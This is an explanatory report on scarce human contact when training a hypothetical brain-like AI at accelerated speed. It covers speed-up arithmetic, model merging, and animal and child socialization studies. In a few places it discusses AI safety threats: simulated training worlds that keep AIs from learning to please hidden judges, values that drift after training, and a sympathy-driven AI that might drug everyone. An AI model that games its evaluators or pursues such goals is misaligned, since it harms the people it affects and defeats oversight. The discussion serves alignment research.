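# Scarce human contact in the accelerated training of a brain-like AI

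## What an accelerated upbringing is and why human contact runs short

An accelerated upbringing is a way of training an artificial intelligence that would learn as a child does, from the events of its own life, but would live through them much faster. Twenty years of experience might take a week of computing. The people raising it would still talk, listen and think at human speed, so their time with it would fill only a small part of its life. If they want it to learn its values partly from people, they have to decide how to use that time.

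Nobody has built an AI of this kind. Claims about raising one therefore rest on theory, studies of animals and children, and experiments with current AI systems, which work differently. Much of the theory comes from a few writers.

### A learner built like a brain

One of them is Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research. Byrnes uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean an algorithm that can figure things out and get things done roughly as well as capable adults can, even when nobody has taught it how. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical AGI that learns and gets its motives through the same kinds of algorithm as a human brain, whether engineers copy those algorithms from neuroscience or discover them independently. Byrnes nevertheless expects such a system to have radically nonhuman motives unless its designers take trouble to prevent it.

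In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes hypothesizes that more than 90% of the human brain starts out empty, like a neural network with random connection strengths. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he calls this part the learning subsystem and the rest the steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and it builds up everything a person comes to know. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, starts with its rules in place. It supplies the innate drives and rewards that make food, warmth and play feel good and draw a baby's attention to faces and voices.

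A fixed set of rules is hard to apply to situations nobody could foresee. An AI and neuroscience researcher, explaining Byrnes's theory in Asterisk, gives the example of making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. The shame comes from the steering subsystem, which has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes explains this with circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each one takes input from the learning subsystem and learns to predict one steering signal. Inputs that improve the prediction keep their connections, and the rest gradually lose them. After enough practice, just thinking of the scientist's raised eyebrow can trigger an evolutionarily old reaction.

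The drives come with the brain, but what they attach to depends on the life it leads. An upbringing could therefore matter for a brain-like AGI, but it could not be enough on its own. Programmers would write most of the steering subsystem, and if they left out social drives, parental affection would not add them. Byrnes points to people who have raised wolves or chimpanzees in loving homes, sometimes with gruesome results.

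The theory has some support. A 2023 map of the mouse brain shows a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes's theory places evolution's instructions. But the *Asterisk* writer calls the details far from validated and says many AI researchers expect large language models to suffice without these brain mechanisms. If they do, the theory has little relevance to AI safety.

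The other feature that sets a brain apart from a language model is continual learning, which never stops and has no line between training and use. A language model's connection strengths change during training and then stay fixed, and whatever it picks up in conversation is held in temporary activity. Byrnes imagines a mind that meets two claims in tension, that demand curves usually slope down and that many studies find no job losses from minimum wages. It works out a subtler view that fits both, and then builds on that view. A brain-like AGI would do this by the same process in its first year and its thirtieth, so its whole lifetime would be one training run.

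This is commercially attractive because a developer could raise one learner to adulthood, copy it a thousand times, and give each copy only the on-the-job training it needs. It also means that the learner is never a finished product. It keeps reading and thinking, so even if its intentions are good today, they may be different in six months. Byrnes compares its makers to an honest politician who has just taken office and wants to stay honest, but has only partial remedies, such as regular talks with a sensible friend.

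### Why in a simulation

A learner that could think faster than a person would benefit mostly when learning from books, recorded video and virtual worlds, because it could go through these faster, while the physical world runs at a fixed speed. Byrnes expects even bodily skills such as bouncing a ball or operating a robot to come largely from virtual practice, with some real-world experience.

Safety is the other reason. Jacob Cannell, who writes on brain-inspired AI, argues in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) that developers should test AGI designs in simulation for the same reason engineers test nuclear weapons that way. His simboxes (short for simulation sandboxes) would range from a text game run by a language model to whole fantasy worlds, with magic replacing technology. The AIs inside would grow up knowing nothing about computers, so they would have no reason to suspect they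 lived in one. Panels of people would watch from outside and score how the AIs treated one another.

That is a plan for testing designs, and its approach to human contact is almost the opposite of an upbringing's. Cannell wants to keep the scores from the inhabitants so that they cannot learn to please the judges, whereas someone raising a learner wants at least some human responses to reach it and change it. Cannell does allow that careful human participation, perhaps through avatars inside the world, may prove useful or even necessary early on.

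### How much faster than a person

The speed-up is the number of seconds the learner experiences for each second of wall-clock time, which is time as the human staff measure it. A subjective year is a year of the learner's experience, however little wall-clock time it takes.

Byrnes argues for a large speed-up by comparing chips with neurons. A 2 gigahertz chip switches every half a nanosecond, while he estimates, with low confidence, that most operations in neurons are accurate to about 5 milliseconds. That makes the chip about 10 million times faster. Brains compensate by doing an enormous number of things at once, and engineers may be much worse at arranging that. Even if they are 10,000 times worse, the learner would still run at 1,000 times human speed and get through 20 subjective years in about a week.

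This figure is more an illustration than a forecast. Byrnes warns that the true figure could be much lower or higher, and elsewhere says he expects a speedup of 10 to 100 times. An older calculation of his uses a different method and gives a result in that range. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II, trained for 14 days on about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Thirty years of a human brain's activity might take 10²⁴. At AlphaStar's rate, that would take 140 days, or about 80 subjective seconds per second. But AlphaStar reached that rate partly by playing many short games at once, which isn't comparable to living one long life.

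Cannell thinks a large speed-up for a single brain-sized mind is unlikely on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most current AI runs, because they read memory too slowly. A GPU of 2022 could do about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes a second from its memory. A brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. Even at one bit each, they would take up about 10 terabytes, which would require about 1,000 GPUs holding 10 gigabytes apiece. Each GPU would need a hundredth of a second to read its 10 gigabytes once, which allows 100 steps of thought a second. Cannell assumes neurons fire at about that rate at most, so the cluster would run the mind at only about human speed.

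The GPU cluster does have plenty of spare arithmetic capacity, though. Once a GPU has fetched a connection strength, it can apply it to hundreds of learners in little more time than it takes for one. So Cannell expects such a cluster to run 100 to 1,000 learners side by side at real time or somewhat faster, provided they share most of what they know. Adding more GPUs would mostly add more learners. He makes an exception for neuromorphic chips, which would store each connection strength where the calculation happens, as a synapse does, but he expects the first AGI to come before they are ready.

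Byrnes replied in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that a mind needs far less memory than a count of synapses suggests. He guessed that about a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge found in a language model, and that this knowledge might compress to 10¹⁰ bits. For the whole cortex, that scales to about 10 gigabytes, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. One high-end gaming graphics card could read that much data 100 times a second, and Byrnes gave 75% odds that one card would be enough to run a human-level AGI at human speed.

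In June 2024 Byrnes conceded that memory savants such as Kim Peek, who reportedly knew some 9,000 books nearly by heart, made 100 gigabytes a safer upper limit, but he did not change his main probability estimate. Commenting on a draft, Cannell had also objected that tightly packed memories would take extra computation to use. Byrnes doubts this, but he lists the possibility that a mind needs 10 to 100 terabytes among the ways he could be badly wrong.

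Byrnes's figure is for running a mind at human speed, but it bears on how much faster the mind could run. If a mind fits on one card, a building full of cards could speed it up, as long as the work divides well between them. If it needs a thousand cards, the same building has much less room to speed it up. Nobody can settle this without the algorithm, so for now a planner has to treat any speed-up from about 1 to 1,000 as possible.

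A learner at Cannell's end of that range lives at real time and can hold an ordinary conversation, but there would be hundreds of learners, so this helps the staff less than it appears to. Byrnes suggests that ten copies of one learner could each talk to a different person for an hour and then merge what they had learned. That might work, but some lessons have to come in order, as multiplication comes before advanced algebra, and no one knows how much of growing up is like that. Even if merging worked perfectly, the conversations would still take ten people, so the shortage would be of staff instead of hours.

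### The price of conversation

Live contact means two-way interaction in which a real person responds to this particular learner. At 1,000 times human speed, a person's ten-second pause before answering lasts nearly three hours for the learner. The staff could slow the learner to their own pace while they talked, but then an hour of computing would yield one hour of experience instead of 1,000.

Byrnes concludes that if an upbringing requires thousands of hours of real-time conversation, that conversation will take up most of the training time. With staff working in shifts around the clock, 3,000 hours of conversation take about 18 weeks, while everything else in the learner's 20 years takes one week. A developer may also have to repeat the upbringing many times before a learner turns out well.

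Teams that put in those hours would then be at a strong disadvantage against teams that had convinced themselves, "rightly or wrongly" in Byrnes's words, that they could skip them. Worryingly, a team that wrongly skipped them would save just as much time as one that rightly did, and its mistake might not show until later. Byrnes expects similar pressure on any safeguard that slows an AI down. He concludes that researchers should look for ways to minimize live contact while still producing a learner that cares about people. Whether the learner needs any live contact is a further question.

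The argument is stronger at higher training speeds. At 10 times human speed, 20 subjective years take two years even without conversation, and 3,000 hours of talk add about 17%, which a careful team might well accept. At 100 times, the run takes about ten weeks, and the talk nearly triples that. The total delay also depends on the number of attempts. Byrnes once guessed that one or two full-length runs might be enough, with many smaller trials beforehand, and a developer can copy a successful learner without repeating the conversation. On those assumptions, the careful team loses a few months once, which could still be decisive in a close race.

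Developers who will accept neither the delay nor an upbringing without people can make human time go further in four ways. They can hold check-ins, which are periods of live contact at set times or at the learner's request. They can use batched review, in which people judge records of the learner's life after the event, many at a time. With enough of these recorded judgements, called labels, they can train a learned reward, a model that scores the learner's behaviour in place of a person. They can also build human models, which speak, answer or act as a person would and can do so at the learner's speed.

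## Counting the human contact available

The amount of human contact available depends first on how much wall-clock time each of the learner's subjective years takes. With a speed-up of k, a subjective year takes 1/k of an ordinary year. The last column below assumes that somebody is with the learner for a thousandth of the wall-clock time.

| Speed-up (k) | One subjective year lasts | 20 subjective years last | Staff time per subjective year at 0.1% presence |
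|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 20 years | 8.8 hours |
| 10 | 36.5 days | 2 years | 53 minutes |
| 100 | 3.65 days | 73 days | 5.3 minutes |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 7.3 days | 32 seconds |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 17.5 hours | 3.2 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 10.5 minutes | 0.03 seconds |

A fast learner would get just seconds of human contact per subjective year only if the speed-up were extreme or people were hardly ever there. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective year lasts about as long as one work shift, so a few people taking turns could sit with the learner through its whole childhood.

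Just sitting there would not achieve much, though. To hold a conversation, the staff have to slow the learner to their own pace, and time at that pace is the scarce resource.

### The cost of slowing down

Suppose the learner will have L hours of experience in all and will spend a share f of them at human pace. Those hours take fL hours on the wall clock, and the rest of its life takes (1 − f)L/k. Dividing L by the sum gives the effective speed-up:

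effective speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

This has the same form as Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate the gain from speeding up only part of a program. As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the effective speed-up approaches its upper limit of 1/f. A learner that spends 1% of its life in conversation cannot grow up more than 100 times faster than a person, whatever hardware it runs on.

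Twenty subjective years contain about 175,200 hours. At k = 1,000 and with no live contact, the run takes 175 hours, or just over a week. If 5,000 of the learner's hours are live, f is 2.9% and the run takes about 5,170 hours, or seven months. The effective speed-up drops from 1,000 to 34. Faster chips would hardly help, because even at k = 1,000,000 the run would take 5,000 hours and ten minutes.

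A useful threshold is f = 1/k, where conversation takes as much real time as the rest of the learner's life and the effective speed-up is about half of k. For 20 subjective years at k = 1,000, the threshold is 175 live hours, or less than nine hours per subjective year. At k = 100 it is about 1,750 hours, and at k = 10 about 17,500. A schedule that barely slows training at one speed can therefore remove most of the speed-up at another. Since nobody knows what k will be, it makes little sense to fix the number of live hours before measuring it.

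These totals also hold only if somebody is available around the clock. One person working 40 hours a week would need 125 weeks to provide 5,000 hours of conversation, and the learner would be paused for most of that time.

### Talking to several copies at once

Byrnes's remedy, in which copies of the learner talk to different people and then merge, reduces the formula's first term, which accounts for most of the run time. With n copies, f in that term becomes f/n. Ten copies would get through 5,000 live hours in 500, and the whole run would take about 670 hours, or four weeks instead of seven months. The staff would still have to supply all 5,000 hours. The table shows the results for 20 subjective years at k = 1,000.

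| Live hours | Share of the learner's life | Wall-clock hours, one learner | Effective speed-up, one learner | Wall-clock hours, ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 175 | 1,000 | 175 |
| 50 | 0.03% | 225 | 778 | 180 |
| 175 | 0.1% | 350 | 500 | 193 |
| 500 | 0.29% | 675 | 260 | 225 |
| 5,000 | 2.9% | 5,170 | 34 | 670 |

Byrnes expects an AI to learn almost as much from ten parallel conversations as from ten consecutive ones, especially if they are on different topics. Whether he is right depends on how well several networks can be merged into one by combining their connection strengths, most simply by averaging them. Researchers have tried this many times with language models, with mixed results.

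The most encouraging results come from DiLoCo, a method for training one language model in several data centres at once. Each copy of the model trains on its own share of the text. The system periodically averages the copies' changes, uses the average to update a shared model, and sends that model back to every copy. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) merged the copies every 30 steps and compared the result with ordinary training, which pools the updates at every step, on the same amount of text. With eight copies, a model of 35 million parameters had a loss (its error in predicting unseen text) 3.9% higher than under ordinary training. At 2.4 billion parameters the gap was 1.1%, and with two copies the merged model had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary one.

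Byrnes's copies would also separate for only an hour at a time, so the DiLoCo result counts in his favour. But the DiLoCo copies were all reading the same kind of web text. Ten conversations with ten people are valuable largely because they differ, and copies that have learned different things are harder to merge.

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (*Are we Merging the Right Models?*, 2026) trained five copies of a small language model, one each on mathematics, code, following instructions, multilingual text and refusing harmful requests, and then merged them. With simple averaging, accuracy fell by 14 to 23 percentage points as they extended each copy's training to five times its best length. A method called TIES, which discards small changes and changes that go against the prevailing direction, did better with copies trained past their best length.

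Their results on refusals are the most comparable to an upbringing, because only one of the five copies had trained on refusing. With the largest model, simple averaging never produced a refusal rate above 25.5%, while TIES reached 68.5%. Averaging might similarly weaken a moral lesson that one person taught to one copy. TIES could instead discard the lesson because it conflicted with what the other nine copies had learned.

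The people who talk to the learner will also disagree with one another. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested a similar case by merging up to twelve public versions of the same model, trained for overlapping or even conflicting purposes. Of the six methods, only the oldest and simplest, which adds up all the changes, reliably improved on the original model, generally by less than 1%. TIES, which had handled separate subjects well, performed about as well as the original model.

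Particular facts can also be lost in merging. In one set-up in *In-Cell Learning* (2026), two copies trained on separate texts still recalled 86.6% of their facts after merging. In another, each copy changed only its own layers of the network, so neither could overwrite the other's changes. Recall still fell from 35% and 39% before the merge to 23% and 15% after it, and with four copies it fell to the level of guessing. Changing separate layers didn't prevent the loss because the layers still have to work together.

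Two more findings suggest when merging is most likely to fail. *Will it Merge?* (2026) reports that merging does more damage on tasks the original model was bad at, so it may work better for improving skills a learner already partly has than for teaching it new ones. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) reports that merging successive stages of one model's training consistently worked better than merging models trained in parallel.

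None of these networks learns the way a brain does, so the results are not conclusive for a brain-like AGI, but they suggest that 670 hours is a best case. Frequent merges would probably preserve what the conversations had in common, but would be much less likely to preserve what a single person said to a single copy. A team that relied on merging would need to question the merged learner about individual conversations to find out what it had retained.

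Averaging may be avoidable. Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* suggests that copies could share experience through something like dreams. Brains record the day's events and retrain the cortex on them during sleep, and a learner could do the same with the experiences of its copies. If ten copies split 5,000 live hours evenly, one learner would have to relive 4,500 hours of the others' conversations, which would take only four and a half hours at k = 1,000. However, the learner would be remembering replies it never chose to make, and nobody knows whether that would shape its values as much as having the conversation itself.

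### From hours to bits

Hours only roughly measure how much people can teach, because an hour of talking and an hour of choosing between two options convey very different amounts of information. Bits can measure both. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. They count the different actions a person could take in a given time and ignore variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Perception seems to be no faster. Someone about to solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded has to identify which of roughly 2⁶⁵ arrangements it is in, and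 a record holder did this in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second. The activities in their survey range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The survey lists speech at 39 bits a second. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* summarises the comparison of 17 languages that produced this figure. A syllable carries 5 to 8 bits depending on the language, and languages spoken faster carry less information per syllable, so the number of bits per second hardly varies.

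*What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (Moore, 2025) puts speech at 39 bits a second at the level of sounds but only about 13 at the level of words. Zheng and Meister also get 13 for listening to someone narrate at 160 words a minute. For a learner that already knows the language, 13 seems the better number to plan with, because the learner could guess many of the syllables anyway.

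The main objection to the 10-bit estimate is that it leaves out too much. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a reply by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who think the limit holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think uses most of the information a person handles. This matters little for a label, which is a deliberate choice, but it could matter for live contact, because a person's face and voice reveal things the person did not decide to communicate. Xie and Alanwar note that the 39 bits exclude tone, emotion and the speaker's identity. A learner with a steering subsystem that responds to faces and voices might learn a good deal from these signals.

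A learner can take in a rich signal and still learn very little. Zheng and Meister give the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. Their eyes took in an enormous amount of data, but even if their brains adapted perfectly, the kittens learned only that lines fall within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, which is about two bits of information.

Labeling provides less information than almost anything else a person can do. When a reviewer says which of two actions was better, the answer provides at most one bit, and on average less than half a bit if the trainers could already have predicted it with 90% confidence. At one label a minute, the reviewer provides at most one bit in the time it would take to type 600 bits of text.

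That does not make labels 600 times less useful, because bits measure how many possibilities a message rules out, not how much those possibilities matter. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a short sentence can convey a great deal when both speakers share a language, a history and a situation, because it only has to refer to what they already know. Zheng and Meister make a related point with the game of Twenty Questions, in which 20 well-designed questions can pick out one thing from about a million. A minute of human time should therefore be more useful to a learner that already understands people fairly well and needs help choosing between serious alternatives than to one that still has to find out what a promise is.

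### The running example

The example in the rest of the report is a learner that lives 20 subjective years at k = 1,000, with 500 hours of staff time available.

| Use of staff time | Hours | What it provides | Rough ceiling on information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live contact | 50 | 2.5 hours per subjective year | 1.2 million bits |
| Batched review | 400 | 24,000 labels at a minute each | 24,000 bits |
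| Held-back checks | 50 | 3,000 judgements, if each takes a minute | 3,000 bits, none of which reach the learner |

The upper limit for live contact assumes that the person talks half the time, at 13 bits a second. On these figures, 50 hours of conversation could carry about 50 times as much information as 400 hours of labelling. Much of the conversation would be small talk, whereas every label is about the learner's conduct, so the difference in how much the learner finds out about right and wrong is surely smaller.

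The run takes about 225 hours, or nine and a half days, and live contact takes up about two of those days. Using ten copies of the learner would shorten the run by 45 hours at most, which hardly seems worth the risk of a bad merge, so the example uses only one. Fitting all 500 staff hours into the same period would take about seven people working eight hours a day, some of them on night shifts for the live contact.

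Spread evenly over the learner's life, 50 hours comes to about 25 seconds per subjective day, though nobody would space the contact that way. The labels average one per 7.3 subjective hours. If reviewers spent the full minute allotted to each label watching the learner's life at normal speed, they would see about 0.2% of it. The scheme therefore depends heavily on which moments they review and how well a reward model can generalize from their labels.

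Five hundred hours, about three months of one person's work, is a deliberately tight budget. A developer could easily afford more, but the two main uses of the time scale differently. A hundred times as much review would cost a hundred times as much in wages, but it need not delay the run if enough reviewers work in parallel. A hundred times as much live contact would take 5,000 hours, which would bring the run back to seven months. More live contact therefore takes time as well as money, and a developer in a race has less time to spare than money.

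### How language models compare

For years, language models have trained on text faster than people can read it. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell estimated that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, trained on the equivalent of 5,000 years of human experience in a few months, or at about 10,000 times real time. He assumed 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training and a human rate of 300 tokens a minute, which he rounded to 0.1 billion a year. The human rate is actually closer to 0.16 billion a year, which reduces the total to about 3,200 years, but the speed-up is still around 10,000.

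GPT-3 could train that fast partly because its design processes about a thousand steps of text at once, which works only when the text already exists. A learner living through events has to wait for the results of its actions. Nobody was talking to GPT-3 during that training, so its f was zero.

At Cannell's rate, the learner's 20 years come to about 3 billion tokens, with one human label for every 130,000 of them. According to Xie and Alanwar, a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20. In 50 hours of live contact, with people speaking half the time at 160 words a minute, the learner would hear about 240,000 words, less than 1% of the lower figure. In 5,000 hours it would hear 24 million, which is close to the lower figure. With only 50 hours, nearly all the language it learns from will have to come from books, recordings and models of people.

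## Which parts of an upbringing need a live person

Human contact can activate a growing mind's attachment and social drives, teach it what people value, correct its conduct, and let people see what it has become. A recording might do some of this just as well as a live person, which would leave more of the 50 live hours for the rest.

### The innate response comes first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, thinks parents get credit for work that genes do. He calls this mistake the detached lever fallacy, after a science-fiction plot in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can fly through asteroids. They pry off the lever that controls this power and take it home, and their own ship can then do the same. Yudkowsky thinks loving parents are like that lever, and that they work on human children because evolution built the machinery that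 responds to them.

He supports this with a point from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it also has to detect the cold and respond to it. Similarly, a mind that becomes kind when people treat it kindly is harder to design than one that is kind however it is treated. Programmers who can't build a mind that is always kind should therefore not expect good parenting to make their AI kind.

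The economist Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether they could at least agree that a grown AI will depend on the environment that raised it. Yudkowsky answered that it will depend on how its programmers made the young AI depend on its environment. Byrnes illustrates the difference with a robot that lives in a loving home but is programmed to wander around until it finds a chessboard and then play chess against itself for ten years. The robot has the same surroundings as a child, but it learns only chess.

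Upbringing could still help an AI that has the right machinery. In 2017, David Jilk and three co-authors proposed working out how human social drives function, building them into an AI, and only then raising it among people. In *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, Jilk argues for this approach on the grounds that people have thousands of years of experience with the moral development of children and none with that of an alien kind of mind. He adds that an AI raised this way might see itself as part of the human story. He accepts that its goals would shift as it matured and that nobody could prove it safe, but he thinks such proof is out of reach for any AGI.

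Jilk's argument depends on how closely the learner resembles a child, and an accelerated upbringing weakens that resemblance. Nobody has experience with a childhood in which the learner meets people for only 0.03% of its life. One of Jilk's co-authors, who still takes a cautiously anthropomorphic view of AI in *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, no longer thinks the approach is enough. Human social instincts are hard to copy, and people who have them have taken part in slavery and genocide, partly because everyone around them did.

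### Waking the social drives

Any social drives the programmers install still have to become attached to people. Cannell, in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, thinks that learning what others want is easy, because a learner that lives among other minds has to predict them and can't do that well without modelling their goals. Connecting those models to the learner's own goals is harder, because nobody can tell in advance where in the network the models will form.

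He thinks brains do this through what he calls correlation-guided proxy matching. An old, innate circuit detects something crudely, while newer parts of the brain gradually learn a much better model of the same thing. Because the two are active at the same time, the old circuit can connect to the new one. This has to happen during a particular stage of development, and the connection forms correctly only if early life roughly matches the conditions the species evolved in. Otherwise, the drive can attach to the wrong thing, as when a gosling imprints on a person.

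If Cannell is right, a little contact at the right age could have a large effect, and the same contact later might have very little. In the classic test of this, Freedman, King and Elliot (1961, *Critical period in the social development of dogs*) kept litters of puppies with their mothers in fenced one-acre fields, away from people, from 2 to 14 weeks of age. They brought puppies indoors at different ages, played with them for a week, and returned them to the field.

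CattleDog Publishing's *Puppy Behavior* describes the design in more detail. The study used five litters of cocker spaniels and three of beagles. Twenty-nine puppies had their week indoors starting at 2, 3, 5, 7 or 9 weeks old, with three half-hour sessions a day, and five control puppies had none. The three-week-olds climbed all over a person who lay still on the floor. The five-week-olds were wary but were playing by the end of the first session, while the nine-week-olds took until the fourth day.

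At 14 weeks the experimenters began two weeks of tests, during which every puppy met people daily. By the end, only the controls scored significantly lower when a person handled them. The experimenters then spent three more months socializing one of the controls, and it barely improved. So dogs that had ten and a half hours of human company at almost any point in their first nine or ten weeks could live with people, while the controls couldn't.

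Freedman and colleagues concluded that dogs could not form normal relationships with people unless they were socialized before 14 weeks. That is a strong conclusion to draw from five control puppies, only one of which had the longer treatment. No group had its week of socialization between 10 and 14 weeks, so the experiment also can't show when in that period the change happens. *Refining Dog Husbandry and Care* treats 3 to 14 weeks as an especially sensitive time but advises against strict limits, because animals never stop learning.

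Fuller (1967), in *Experiential deprivation and later behavior*, proposed instead that the damage seen in isolated dogs comes from the stress of suddenly emerging into a busy world. If so, an isolated animal may be capable of normal behaviour but too overwhelmed to show it. For a learner that spends years in a simulation before it meets anyone, a gradual introduction might then prevent a failure that would otherwise look permanent.

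Dogs also become attached to people unusually easily. In *Attachment behavior of adult dogs living in rescue centers*, Gacsi, Topal and colleagues review evidence that puppies are drawn to people whether or not people feed them, and that even punishment doesn't stop them from approaching a handler. In one experiment, a human calmed puppies separated from their companions better than another dog did. Their own study found that adult dogs in rescue centres began to treat a stranger as an attachment figure after three short handling sessions. A week of play can do so much for a puppy largely because thousands of years of domestication have already inclined dogs to bond with people.

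Harlow (1959), in *Love in Infant Monkeys*, kept four infant monkeys from any physical contact with other monkeys or with the cloth-covered dummies that served as mothers for the other infants. After about eight months he gave them access to the dummies. In a strange room, a cloth mother reassured them far less than it reassured infants that had grown up with one.

Harry and Margaret Harlow reported in 1962 that infant monkeys with only a cloth mother developed apparently normal social behaviour if they could play with other infants for about 20 minutes a day. This is encouraging when staff are scarce, because other learners could be the playmates and run at full speed. But the young monkeys were learning to get along with monkeys. Freedman's control puppies had their mothers and littermates all along and still grew up afraid of people. Playmates might therefore teach a learner to be sociable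 without teaching it to care about humans.

The best evidence on children comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, a randomized trial in Romania led by Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah. The trial included 136 children aged 6 to 31 months who were living in institutions, half of whom were assigned to foster families. At three and a half, 49% of the foster group had a secure attachment to their caregiver, compared with 18% of the other group. A year later, the average IQ was 81 in the foster group and 73 in the other group, compared with 109 among children from the same city who had always lived with their families. Children who moved to foster families before the age of about two generally did best.

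The trial changed a child's whole life, so it can't separate the effect of attention from the effects of toys, quiet or a home. It also didn't test small amounts of attention. But the children in institutions did have adults around them, working in shifts and dividing their time among many children. The running example, with seven people working shifts, is uncomfortably similar. Two or three of them could provide all 50 live hours, which would at least let the learner get to know somebody. Even then, if one of them went home to sleep for eight hours, the learner would go 333 subjective days without seeing that person.

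None of these experiments gave the young a recording in place of company, so they don't show whether it takes a live person to activate the drives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) thinks it doesn't for one important drive, which he calls Sympathy Reward. This drive makes it pleasant for the learner to think that someone it regards as a friend is happy, and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. He expects an AI could acquire it by watching a lot of video, provided its innate circuits respond to human faces and voices as ours do.

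Video would also let programmers check whether the AI sympathizes with the right things. Byrnes worries about an AI that cares as little about people as most people do about bacteria, and about one that devotes resources to the welfare of teddy bears. Programmers could test for both with recordings before any staff member had spent an hour talking with the AI.

### Learning what people value

Byrnes thinks that children learn most of what they get from other people by watching them, and that interaction may be more of an extra. Watching can be active. A child at the edge of a group chooses whom to look at, guesses what they will do next, and practises it alone later. An accelerated AI could do all of this with recordings. At k = 1,000, it could get through 10,000 hours of video in ten hours of wall-clock time.

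Byrnes supports this with *The Anthropology of Childhood*, anthropologist David Lancy's survey of childhood across many societies. Lancy found that adults rarely teach children directly, and when they do, they mostly aim to control and manage the child's behaviour. Children learn the skills their community depends on without lessons. Byrnes concludes that educated Westerners overrate explicit instruction because they grew up with so much of it.

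Lancy's survey is good evidence against the idea that an upbringing needs thousands of hours of lessons, but it is weaker evidence that video would be enough. The children he describes live among the people they watch. They can ask for things, get in the way, and notice who laughs at them, so a society with very little teaching can still have a great deal of interaction. And if adults step in mainly to manage behaviour, then they don't leave conduct to observation, and conduct is the part of an upbringing that someone worried about an AI's values would most want to get right.

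In 2003 Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu compared how well babies learn from a live person and from a recording. They gave nine-month-old American babies 12 sessions of 25 minutes each with Mandarin speakers, who read to them and played with toys. Afterwards the babies could tell apart two Mandarin consonants about as well as babies in Taiwan. Other babies had the same number of sessions with the same speakers and material, but on video or as sound alone. They did no better than babies who had heard only English.

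Later experiments suggest that the screen itself wasn't the problem. Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff taught new verbs to 36 toddlers aged 24 to 30 months. The toddlers learned from a person in the room or on a video call, but not from a recording of someone else's call, in which the speaker's responses didn't fit what the toddlers were doing. In 2018 Sarah Lytle, Adrian Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl let nine-month-olds start Mandarin videos by touching a screen, either alone or with another baby. Only the babies with a partner showed signs of learning in their brain responses.

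It helps young children a great deal if somebody responds, or at least if somebody else is there. It is much less clear that the same would be true of an AI. Language models have learned Mandarin, and nearly everything else they know, from recorded text. The babies heard the same sounds from the video, so some part of their brains probably favored learning from the live speaker. In a brain-like AGI, the steering subsystem would do this, and its programmers could decide whether it treats recorded people the same way.

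Developers could also do things that no parent can. People tend to imitate those they admire and adopt their values, so Byrnes suggests labelling videos to show which characters deserve admiration. A developer could directly adjust how the learner feels about each person it watches, while parents can only hope that their teenager looks up to the right classmates. Byrnes also suggests rewarding the learner whenever it pays attention to a happy character, which he admits sounds stupid. He doesn't know whether any of this would work.

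If recordings could teach the learner what people value, staff could label the videos before the run began, when nobody would be waiting for them, and reuse the labels in every later attempt. Fifty hours of conversation would have to be repeated each time a developer started over. Recordings therefore look like the sensible default for this purpose. But the learner would still have to care about what it saw, and it could know what people approve of without wanting their approval.

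### Approval and correction

Byrnes thinks video isn't enough to make a learner want approval. His term for the drive behind this is Approval Reward, which has the same basis as Sympathy Reward but applies when the other person is thinking about the learner. It makes being with a friend pleasant when the friend is pleased with you and painful when the friend is disappointed. Byrnes thinks this grows into a wish to be liked, then into pride, and eventually into a picture of oneself as an honest or helpful person. A recording can't start this process because nobody in it is thinking about the learner.

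Byrnes thinks sympathy on its own would be dangerous, because a powerful AI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everybody to a table and put them on a heroin drip. He relies on Approval Reward to make the AI respect other people's wishes and social norms. If he is right, video can provide most of the hours of an upbringing, but live people are still needed to teach that respect.

In his proposal for that part, a person talks to the AI and sets it a problem, the AI solves it, and the person says "great!" He says this is the only idea he has. He gives no number of hours, and the person may not always have to answer at once. The drive, as he describes it, depends on the learner believing that somebody is thinking about the learner. A person who reads about something the learner did and replies an hour later is doing that too, although at k = 1,000 the reply would arrive six subjective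 weeks later. The toddlers learned only from a speaker who responded to them, which is a reason to doubt that delayed replies would be enough at first.

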